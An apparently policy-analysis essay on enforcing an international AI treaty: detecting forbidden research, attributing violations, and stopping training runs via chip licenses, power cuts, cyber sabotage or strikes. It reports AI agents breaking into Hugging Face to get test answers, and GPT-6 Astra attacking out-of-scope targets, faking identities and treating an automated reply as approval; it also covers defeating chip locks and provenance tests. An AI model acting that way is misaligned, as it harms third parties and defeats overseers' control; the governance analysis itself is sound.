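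Suppose a hospital's researchers publish a way to train image models with half the memory. The draft permits the method if it works only on scans, but may forbid it if it works equally well on language models, even if the paper never mentions language. To find out, a reader has to understand the method, guess how it would behave at a larger scale, and perhaps run an experiment. A narrow classifier trained on forbidden papers would catch close imitations but do worst on original ideas, which matter most. Researchers could also learn to avoid the words that trigger it.

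People can make these judgments, as patent examiners and peer reviewers already do. The workload is manageable for published papers. If 100,000 relevant papers appeared each year, about 30 full-time reviewers could read them all at half an hour each. Reviewing code would take more people. A laboratory with 1,000 programmers who each make five changes a day would need over a hundred reviewers at ten minutes per change, and most changes would mean little outside their project.

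A supervised general model could do the first reading. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its data for possible violations and pass them on for further review. Outside agents seem much better, since a cheating company can also tamper with its own. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only its conclusion, so that foreign inspectors never see the code. They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years' work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

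Under the strict reading of "narrow tools alone", such tools are enough here only because human institutions count as part of them. Without a general model, the enforcer needs many more expert readers and will miss more, but it doesn't need an agent that chooses its own targets. If the enforcer does use a general model, it would have to guard that model about as carefully as the chips, because a model that can recognize an important advance in AI research can probably help to make one.

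Reviewers may never see much of the forbidden research. Anyone is allowed to keep up to 16 H100s outside a declared facility, which is enough to test many ideas on small models, and a theoretical insight needs no chips. A general agent couldn't review this hidden work either unless it had access to private computers and conversations everywhere. Without that access, an enforcer has to rely on colleagues to report it, and on noticing when well-known researchers stop publishing or move to an employer with no obvious use for them.

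## Attributing a violation to a state or company

Inspectors who find 1,200 unregistered chips in Norvale's cold store still have to show who is responsible for the violation. Norvale has hidden its role behind a shell company, a foreign reseller and engineers who log in from abroad. The enforcer has to answer four questions, each of which requires different evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | Software that helps | What people decide |
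| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What are the chips doing? | Network equipment, code, saved weights | Disk search, tests of a model's origin | Whether the activity breaks the rule |
| Who owns them? | Serial numbers, leases, company registers | Registry lookup, ownership-network analysis | Who controls a chain of companies |
| Who ordered the work? | Contracts, pay records, logins | Matching of logs and records | Which explanation fits best |
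| Did a government know? | Intercepted messages, budgets, informants | Translation and search | What officials knew and intended |

### From the chips to the government

Inspectors can test the government's claim that the servers are mining cryptocurrency by checking how they are connected. Mining machines hardly need to exchange data, but chips that train a large model together do, so a miner would have little reason to buy racks of expensive network cable. Code and saved weights would be better evidence, though an operator who expects inspectors will have encrypted or erased the disks.

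If a chip registry exists, investigators can use serial numbers to trace the chips to the reseller. After that they have to rely on company records. Ownership-network software draws a graph of companies, directors, lenders and addresses, then searches it for links between the shell company and anyone with a reason to train a model. The software has to trace control as well as money, because multiplying the shares along a chain of companies can understate a link. If Norvale owns 60 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of another, which owns 60 percent of the shell company, Norvale's ultimate share is only 22 percent, but it can outvote the other owners at every step. The software also has to discount weak links, such as a shared address where a law firm has registered thousands of unrelated companies.

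The owner may have rented the chips to someone else, so the enforcer also needs to know who ordered the work. Investigators of cyberattacks face the same problem. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes an American indictment of five Chinese army officers whose servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends, in line with business hours in Shanghai. Working hours are weak evidence, because they would fit Singapore or Perth equally well and anyone can fake them with a timer. In a stronger case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to trace the online name "cpyy" to a real person. Photographs in that man's online album then led the researcher to the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Some other security companies are more skeptical of evidence about online identities.

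The hardest thing to establish is what a government knew, since the evidence is mostly in private conversations. A treaty can make this question less important. Once the enforcer gives Norvale's government the address of the cold store, the government knows about it, and under the MIRI draft it has to explain itself and let inspectors in. If it refuses, other states have a reason to hold it responsible from that day, whatever it knew before. But the request also warns Norvale, which may empty the building before inspectors arrive.

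### Technical traces and political judgment

Rid and Buchanan divide the attribution of cyberattacks into three layers. The technical layer covers how an intrusion worked. The operational layer covers what kind of attack it was, including its overall design and the attacker's profile. The strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from technical to political questions, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it. For example, inspectors could know exactly how many calculations Norvale's chips had performed without knowing whether a minister had approved them.

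Rid and Buchanan give the example of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks that came to light in 1998. Digital traces alone did not identify the culprit, so investigators also used intercepted signals, human sources and old overhead pictures of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high confidence. This favors an enforcer backed by national intelligence services over a treaty body that has only inspectors.

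A hidden data center is easier to attribute than a cyberattack in one respect, because it stands on some state's territory. Rid and Buchanan point out that Syria could recognize Israeli aircraft from their type or flight path without knowing who the pilots were. Inspectors who find the data center know which government can close it, even if they never identify the engineers. This advantage shrinks if the violator spreads its training run over many countries.

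Investigators also tend to find the culprit they expect. In Rid and Buchanan's hypothetical example, Saudi officials trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran gave the orders. American analysts might likewise assume that the Chinese government is responsible whenever a Chinese company has unregistered chips. Rid and Buchanan suggest having a separate team repeat the analysis when the stakes are high enough. An enforcer could assign the second analysis to a team from a country with different suspicions.

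### Testing where a model came from

Inspectors who recover a trained model may need to know whether it derives from an older one, because that can determine whether training it was a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a new training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is legal with approval, but further training of an old model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

If inspectors have the weights of both the suspect model and its possible parent, they can compare them directly. Further training usually changes the weights only a little, so a modified copy stays close to its parent, whereas models trained separately from different random starting points show almost no match. A violator can defeat a simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers. A good test therefore has to undo such rearrangements first.

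If inspectors can only question the models, they can give both the same prompts and count how often the answers agree. The usual measure of whether the agreement is surprising is

z = (observed agreement − p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the agreement expected between unrelated models and n is the number of prompts. Suppose p is 40 percent and two models agree on 50 percent of 1,000 prompts. Then z is about 6.5, far beyond what chance would produce. But models can also agree because their developers used the same web pages, or because one developer trained its model on the other's answers. If unrelated models with similar training data agree 48 percent of the time, z falls to 1.3, which is unremarkable. The result depends heavily on which models the tester chooses for comparison.

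Suppose inspectors don't know the parent of a seized model, so they compare the model with 100 published ones. If their test wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated pairs, they have a 63 percent chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. They would need a much stricter threshold or a second test. A test's accuracy on ordinary models is also weak evidence of its accuracy on a copy that somebody has retrained to disguise its origin. And a correct match identifies the parent model, which anyone may have downloaded, so it can't by itself identify the violator.

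### How OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers

In July 2026, investigators reconstructed an AI attack without the developer's help but still didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They could list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

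OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report dates that contact to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives July 16, based on a talk by the company. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI found agents misbehaving in an internal test of hacking ability. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account.

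When OpenAI reported those credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These matches connected the two investigations. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

Hugging Face might have come to suspect OpenAI on its own, because it had the server name. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which included answers the agents had submitted to the test. But the server name could also have meant that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI's own records made it possible to rule that out, and OpenAI handed over the crucial information voluntarily.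 A company hiding a forbidden training run would be more likely to claim that hackers had used its servers.

The case also shows why it can be hard to establish what an organization knew. On June 27, OpenAI's security staff had traced suspicious network activity to a run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages the agents were exchanging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Similarly, if inspectors learned that government engineers had visited Norvale's cold store, this would show that some state employees knew, but not that the state's leaders did.

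OpenAI says nobody at the company ordered the break-in. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test. When agents exceed their instructions, an enforcer may find an owner and an operator but no one who ordered the violation. A treaty should therefore state in advance that the operator is responsible.

In a less noticeable incident, the victim was even more dependent on the developer. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. A portal's logs might show that someone had opened the files and from which network address, but not necessarily that the visitor was an AI agent or who was running it. Rid and Buchanan observe that agencies often don't investigate an intrusion that causes no obvious damage, so even useful logs may go unread. An outsider could have identified OpenAI only if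 someone had noticed the visit and then traced the address to a company willing to open its records.

### Evidence that a rival would accept

An enforcer can know who is responsible for a violation and still fail to convince anyone else. After the Nord Stream gas pipelines exploded in 2022, Denmark, Germany and Sweden jointly confirmed to the UN Security Council that the explosions were deliberate, but this did not settle who had caused them. Teague and colleagues cite the case as an example of how hard it is to attribute undersea sabotage.

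Part of the difficulty is that other governments have to judge the accuser as well as the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this precise:

odds of guilt after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if guilty ÷ chance of this evidence if innocent)

Let f be the chance, in a listener's opinion, that the accuser would present such evidence against an innocent party, by mistake or on purpose. The fraction in brackets then can't exceed 1 ÷ f, however impressive the evidence looks. The table uses invented values and assumes every listener starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that Norvale's government is guilty.

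| Listener | f | Highest belief in guilt afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The enforcer's own analysts | 0.1% | 99% |
| A friendly government | 1% | 92% |
| A neutral government | 5% | 69% |
| A rival government | 20% | 36% |

Evidence that the rival can check for itself helps it far more than further evidence from a source it distrusts. The enforcer could let Chinese and American inspectors each pick 30 chips at random from the cold store and ask the manufacturers about the serial numbers. To frame Norvale, somebody would have to plant real chips and also corrupt the sales records of companies in several countries, which is much harder than forging an intelligence report.

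Publishing details can also make an accusation more credible. In 2012, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta discussed an attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence that linked them. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers, by contrast, described six victims and the timing of the thefts. Rid and Buchanan think these details strengthened the American accusation, even though the indictment revealed few technical traces, fewer than a private company's earlier report.

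But publicity also warns the accused. The operators of one spying campaign dismantled it within an hour of a public report about it. If Norvale could react that quickly, the enforcer would want inspectors ready to enter before it made an accusation. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* notes that states have become better at attribution and treats the timing of a public accusation as a separate decision.

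Outside reviewers can make a claim more believable if they control what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, reviewed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13, which excluded the activity in May and June that OpenAI later described in its own report. A treaty should let inspectors choose the period, because an accused state would have a strong incentive to choose a favorable one.

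People interpret the same evidence differently depending on whom they suspect. Schneier, a security expert, says that the Hugging Face attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. Even with identical logs, American officials would probably have been much slower to accept that it was an accident.

### What a general agent could add

Rid and Buchanan argued that no technical routine could fully automate attribution. They wrote before language models could read attack logs, and Hugging Face's investigation suggests that software can now do much of the technical work. The investigation required a model with broad abilities, which counts against the strict reading of "narrow tools alone", but it did not require an agent with a goal of its own. Without general models, the company would probably have needed days instead of hours. An enforcer could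 usually wait that long if it had other grounds for stopping the chips in the meantime.

The investigators also had trouble finding a model to process the attack data. Commercial models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. An enforcer should have a suitable model ready in advance, and rival governments would want to know whose model it was.

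A general agent could save more time in a case with hundreds of shell companies and records in thirty languages, where it could follow each lead without waiting for instructions. But identifying OpenAI was delayed because, for a week after the break-in ended on July 13, neither company had compared its records with the other's. Either an agent or a short script with access to both sets of records could have spotted the matching credentials immediately.

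An agent could try to get the missing records by breaking into the suspect's computers. The enforcer might learn what happened this way, but it would be harder to prove. An agent that can copy files from Norvale's servers can probably also plant files there, and Norvale's government would say that it had. That would raise the rival's f in the formula. Investigators reduce suspicion of planted evidence by sealing the servers in front of witnesses from both sides and letting each side make its own copy.

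The same problem applies to an agent's reasoning. A rival government won't accept an accusation just because a system the accuser trained is certain of it. The rival may be even more suspicious of a more intelligent system, which could build a more convincing false case. If the agent produces serial numbers, payment records and addresses that others can verify, the rival no longer has to trust the agent. But a supervised model or a team of accountants could produce the same evidence, perhaps some weeks later.

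## Stopping a training run

Suppose the enforcer has shown that Norvale is training a forbidden model in the cold store. It now has a few days to stop the run. Switching the chips off for an afternoon would achieve little, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can restart from the latest one. The delay is roughly

delay = work done since the last good copy + time until equivalent chips are running again

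If Norvale saves a copy every hour, a day-long power cut sets it back at most 25 hours. If it permanently loses half its chips midway through a ten-day run, the remaining five days of work take ten. A long delay requires the enforcer to keep the chips switched off, take them away or destroy them. Capturing every saved copy would also work, but the full training state of a model with 100 billion weights takes up less than two terabytes, so an engineer could carry a copy home on one disk.

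The table ranks five methods by how much cooperation they need, starting with the most.

| Method | Who has to cooperate | What the enforcer must know | Likely delay | Are specialized systems enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order to shut down | The host government | The address | As long as the government keeps the site closed | Yes, police can do it |
| Refusing a license | The chip's maker, in advance | Which chips are missing | Until the violator breaks the lock or finds other chips | Yes, once the chips exist |
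| Cutting off power or parts | Utilities or suppliers | The site's supplies | Days for power, longer for parts | Yes |
| Cyber sabotage | Nobody | How the target's network works | Hours to perhaps years | Sometimes, with long preparation |
| Physical destruction | Nobody | The exact location | Until the violator replaces the chips | Yes |

### An order to shut down

If the host government cooperates, police can enter the cold store, cut the power and remove the chips. At eight to a server, 1,200 H100s make 150 servers, which would fit into a few trucks. Shutdown is even simpler at a declared facility, where the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat complete shutdown there as a reliable last resort.

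The main weakness is the time governments spend arguing before a run is stopped. A treaty could require operators to switch off their chips when a complaint arrives and contest it afterwards. This would sometimes stop a legitimate business, but the enforcer could afford to compensate it. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip-hour, six idle days would cost about $520,000 for 1,200 chips and $43 million for 100,000.

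An order doesn't help if the government that should carry it out is running the project, or if nobody has found the chips.

### Chips that stop without a license

A chip can be designed to work only while it has a regulator's permission. The enforcer then stops it by declining to renew that permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that chip makers could deliver as an update to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It works as follows:

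1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, by email if the chip has no internet connection.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the license is meant for that chip and has a higher number than any license it has already used.
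4. The chip permanently records the license number and starts work, subtracting each clock cycle from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid license.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder variant, in which an unlicensed chip can keep running at reduced capacity.

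Letting a chip's permission to run expire works better than sending it an "off" command, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls non-renewal the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

Licensing is also the only one of the five methods that works on chips nobody has found. If a registry shows that 1,200 chips never reached a declared facility, the regulator can refuse to renew their licenses, and Norvale's run stops wherever it is. People decide which licenses to renew, and the software on the chip only checks a signature and subtracts, so it is about as narrow as software can be.

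Each license has to run out before the chips can finish a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 chips can pass the MIRI draft's limit in three days, and one of 100,000 in seven hours. Weekly licenses would therefore last too long to stop big clusters, though satellites can see clusters of that size. Very short licenses are risky because a fault at the regulator could halt legitimate work everywhere. Owners might also save up licenses for later. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after each chip provides signed proof that it has used its old ones.

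### Breaking the lock

Firmware is the quickest way to introduce licenses and the easiest to defeat. If a manufacturer releases a version with a serious flaw, owners who haven't updated past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. Anyone who steals the regulator's key can forge licenses, a risk that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also raises about its proposed "pause button". Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a license.

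Future chips could have stronger locks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across a chip, each checking for permission and controlling some essential operation. Ten thousand of them would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. The flexible design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues instead puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could block training runs above a set size and allow other work. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

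These locks may still be too weak to enforce a low limit. The embedded design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with about a billion dollars. If unlocking one chip cost $100,000, unlocking 10,000 would take the whole billion, but unlocking 290, enough to pass the MIRI limit in 100 days, would cost only $29 million. A state that designs or makes its own chips would be even harder to stop, and Petrie treats defending against states as the more ambitious goal.

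Governments also have to agree on who signs. If a license needs only an American or a Chinese signature, neither country can stop the other from cheating. If it needs both, each country can shut down the other's data centers by withholding its signature. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest limiting this power by always permitting small clusters and certain approved workloads. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that criminals, or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, could use a remote off switch to disable computing infrastructure.

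### Why older chips escape

A chip without such a lock keeps running no matter what the regulator decides. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has the security features needed for the firmware version of the lock. The chip verifies its firmware and can block a return to an older release. But the block only takes effect after somebody installs the update, and an owner hiding chips won't do that. Governments could order known owners to install it, or manufacturers could make installation a condition of the warranty.

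For chips that can't be updated, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking a census, then recalling some of the chips to add the mechanism. They think a census could cover most data center chips because a few large companies own them, but they doubt it could rule out secret government sites. A ban would need the lock most at those sites.

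*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that full on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. That makes five and a half to eight years in total. As of April 2026, the paper rated mechanisms for counting a chip's operations as having no working prototypes.

Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, and Nvidia has tracking software, but neither makes a chip stop. *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act wouldn't either, and that Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. Nvidia opposed kill switches in 2025, saying that deliberate backdoors are only dangerous vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily,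 2025).

Petrie thought in 2024 that the firmware version could be ready within a year. Lack of demand from governments and chip makers has probably held it back since then more than any engineering problem.

### Cutting off power and parts

A utility can disconnect the cold store within minutes, but Norvale may have a generator. Supplying 1.2 megawatts would take about 7,000 liters of diesel a day, so two or three tanker trucks could fuel the whole ten-day run. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 20 tankers every day, which police could easily notice and stop. Cutting the power therefore works best against large sites without their own gas supply or power station. The enforcer also has to know which line serves the site, or it may cut off a hospital instead.

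Withholding spare parts is much slower. If a tenth of Norvale's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace any, it would lose only about 0.3 percent during a ten-day run. Parts matter more to a state that wants to keep building data centers for years. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling and maintaining advanced chipmaking equipment for China, and congressional leaders want to attach it to the American defense bill. Without maintenance, factories would gradually produce fewer chips, but the chips already in data centers would keep working.

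Both methods rely on switches, customs officers and lists of banned goods, so an enforcer could manage them without any AI.

### What Stuxnet did

If nobody with access to the site will help, the enforcer might try sabotage through the computer network. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best test case for whether this takes a general agent. It had damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The program looked for a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and, when it found a match, changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

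Stuxnet acted without further human approval, so it resembles a self-driving car more than a tool that gives its results to an analyst. But it couldn't plan, learn or choose a different target, and people had made all the important decisions beforehand. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that the United States and Israel began the operation in 2006 and tested the program on centrifuges of the type it was meant to attack.

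Experts dispute how much it achieved. In 2010 David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Sanger reported internal American estimates that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but also reported that other experts were doubtful. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of its impact was inconclusive and that the attack may on balance have helped Iran.

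Even on the lowest estimate, Stuxnet, a program with no general intelligence, got into an isolated, heavily guarded plant and interfered with its machinery, so sabotage does not always need a general agent. However, Stuxnet's makers had years to prepare, and the plant was still there when they finished, whereas Norvale's run lasts ten days. An enforcer would have to do most of the preparation before it knew the target, which might be feasible for common equipment but not for defenses Norvale had built itself.

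Sabotaging a training run may also have a less lasting effect than sabotaging Iran's centrifuges did, because Norvale could go back to a saved copy, while Iran had to replace the broken machines. The delay is longer if nobody notices the sabotage for weeks, since the recent copies are then spoiled too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that sabotage depends on knowing what is happening inside a rival's project, which is probably possible while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

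### The strongest attackers are general models

The best argument for general models is that they might shorten the preparation from years to days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

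By December, AISI had results from Zero Energy, a much better defended simulation with no deliberately planted way in. The model had to gain administrative control of a company's research systems, starting with no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both times are short enough to matter in a ten-day training run.

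The simulation was easier than a real operation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A state-backed violator would have such a team, and perhaps its own models to help it. After breaking into the network, the enforcer would still have to stop the run and keep it stopped.

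Specialized systems have a longer history. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest in which programs attacked one another's software and defended their own without human help. The programs didn't use language models, though the software ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest. The 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software in which the organizers had planted flaws. The competing systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, and they also found 18 that nobody had planted.

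The 2025 systems were specialized, but they relied on general language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so they weren't narrow tools in the strict sense. They combined these models with older methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program strange inputs until something breaks. They were also built to find and repair flaws in code, which is a smaller task than taking over a defended network.

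Progress in general models carries over directly to this work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30 percent of the medium ones, compared with 15 percent. An enforcer without a general model would probably fall far behind in any operation it had to improvise.

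The model still wouldn't have to act alone. If a GPT-6.2 Astra run paused 50 times, for ten minutes each, so that an officer could approve the next step, it would take about 24 hours instead of 15. Norvale's training run would still have more than a week left. Waiting for approval would seriously hinder the operation only if the defenders reacted within minutes, because they could then close each opening while the officer was still reviewing the step.

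### Hitting the wrong target

More capable models don't necessarily stay within their instructions. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, again with its cyber safeguards off. The test included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the permitted area in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally attacked others.

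It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. An enforcer would need a real person to answer such requests and a system that blocks the action until that person approves it.

The test's main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. OpenAI's own tests also gave the opposite result. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI test Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Which model did better thus depended on who tested them and how. An enforcer shouldn't treat either result as a forecast, because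 every real target would be a new situation.

The problem has also occurred outside simulations. AISI gave models live internet access in tests so that they could download tools, and identified 19 events that went beyond the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

A stray attack is embarrassing and expensive for a company testing its own security, but one by an enforcer could start a war. If the agent strayed from Norvale's servers into a military network, the host government might mistake it for the start of a larger attack and respond before anyone could explain. Even a low error rate would not make this safe. If each operation had a 1 percent chance of hitting something outside its target, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of 50 independent operations did.

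Stuxnet was much safer in this respect. It spread far beyond Natanz, and Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers in September 2010, but it did damage only where it found the equipment it was built to attack. An enforcer could try to combine this narrow targeting with the speed of general models by having a model study a copy of the target's systems in a closed laboratory and suggest a method. People would then review the method and build a program that can do only one thing to one target. If the copy was inaccurate, the program would probably fail, and the team would have to start again with less time. A general agent could adapt during the operation, but an enforcer that fears war may well prefer to let the operation fail than to let an agent improvise.

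### Destroying the chips

An enforcer could bomb a data center without help from anyone inside the country and with very little help from AI. Guided missiles are already specialized machines that strike targets people have chosen. But the enforcer would need the building's exact location and strong evidence that it is a data center rather than something like a refrigerated warehouse.

The delay depends on whether the violator can get more chips. Norvale's 1,200 chips are worth about $37 million, at the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the MIRI draft's figures. A state could easily afford to replace them, but if the chip registry works, it may not find a seller. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, which Aarne and Petrie cite as a case of finding undeclared nuclear sites, had a lasting effect because Syria never rebuilt the reactor.

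Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings, cut off power and interrupted ordinary cloud services, and water from the fire suppression systems did further harm. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A violator with a saved copy of its training run and spare chips elsewhere could also move its work.

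A fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no outside backup. A violator expecting an attack would be unlikely to leave its model without one, so a strike should aim to destroy chips rather than count on erasing the model. Several small sites would be harder to eliminate than one large one, because each needs its own evidence and its own strike, and any that survive can continue at a slower pace.

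## Coercing a state that refuses to comply

Coercion is meant to make a government choose to give up its project. Bombing Norvale's cold store would destroy 1,200 chips without changing the government's mind. If it wanted the project badly enough, it could buy more chips, and the enforcer would then have to find and attack each new site.

### Deterring and compelling

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which uses a threat to keep a state from starting something, from compellence, a word he coined for using a threat to make a state do something, such as closing a data center it has already built. A state can deter by announcing its threat and waiting, but to compel it has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep promising to comply soon. It often also has to start hurting the target and continue until the target gives in.

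Compelling a state to stop something it is already doing is usually harder than deterring it from starting. A government that never builds a forbidden data center can say it never wanted one, but a government that closes one under threat loses its investment and looks weak in public. It may also expect more demands, since the threat worked the first time.

A coercive threat has four requirements. The enforcer needs the capability to do harm, and the target has to believe that it would really use it, which is credibility. The demand has to be clear enough for the target to know what would satisfy it. The target also needs assurance that the pressure will end if it complies. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. A government gives in if

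(p − a) × D > G + H

where D is the damage the enforcer threatens, p the chance of suffering it after refusing, a the chance of suffering it even after complying, G the value of the program, and H the humiliation and expected further demands.

Suppose D is 100, p is 0.6, a is 0.25 and G is 30. The left side is then 35. If the government hasn't started the program, H is close to zero, so the right side is about 30 and the threat deters it. If the program is already running and H is 10, the right side is 40 and the same threat fails. The enforcer could make a bigger threat, but lowering a to 0.15 by making its promises more believable would work just as well. Those promises matter because a target that is certain to be attacked anyway has no reason to comply.

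Narrow tools help most with the demand, by making it specific enough for both sides to check. Instead of the vague "stop developing dangerous AI," the demand can be "bring the hardware with these 1,200 serial numbers to a declared facility by Friday." Monitoring also helps with assurance, because it lets the target prove that it has complied. Software adds to capability by guiding missiles or tracing payments to freeze. It can do little for credibility, which depends on what leaders are willing to risk, and it can't make a government keep its promise to lift sanctions.

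### Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, a paper whose latest references are from 2018, Turchin proposes a plan for coercing the whole world without superintelligence. He starts from Goertzel's AI Nanny but objects that a superintelligent overseer would bring back the control problem it was meant to avoid. He wants an overseer whose power comes from data and other resources rather than general intelligence.

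His plan has four steps:

1. One state gains a decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI, and knows that it has it.
2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It builds a worldwide surveillance system, the "AI Police", which watches for unauthorized AI research and for other dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

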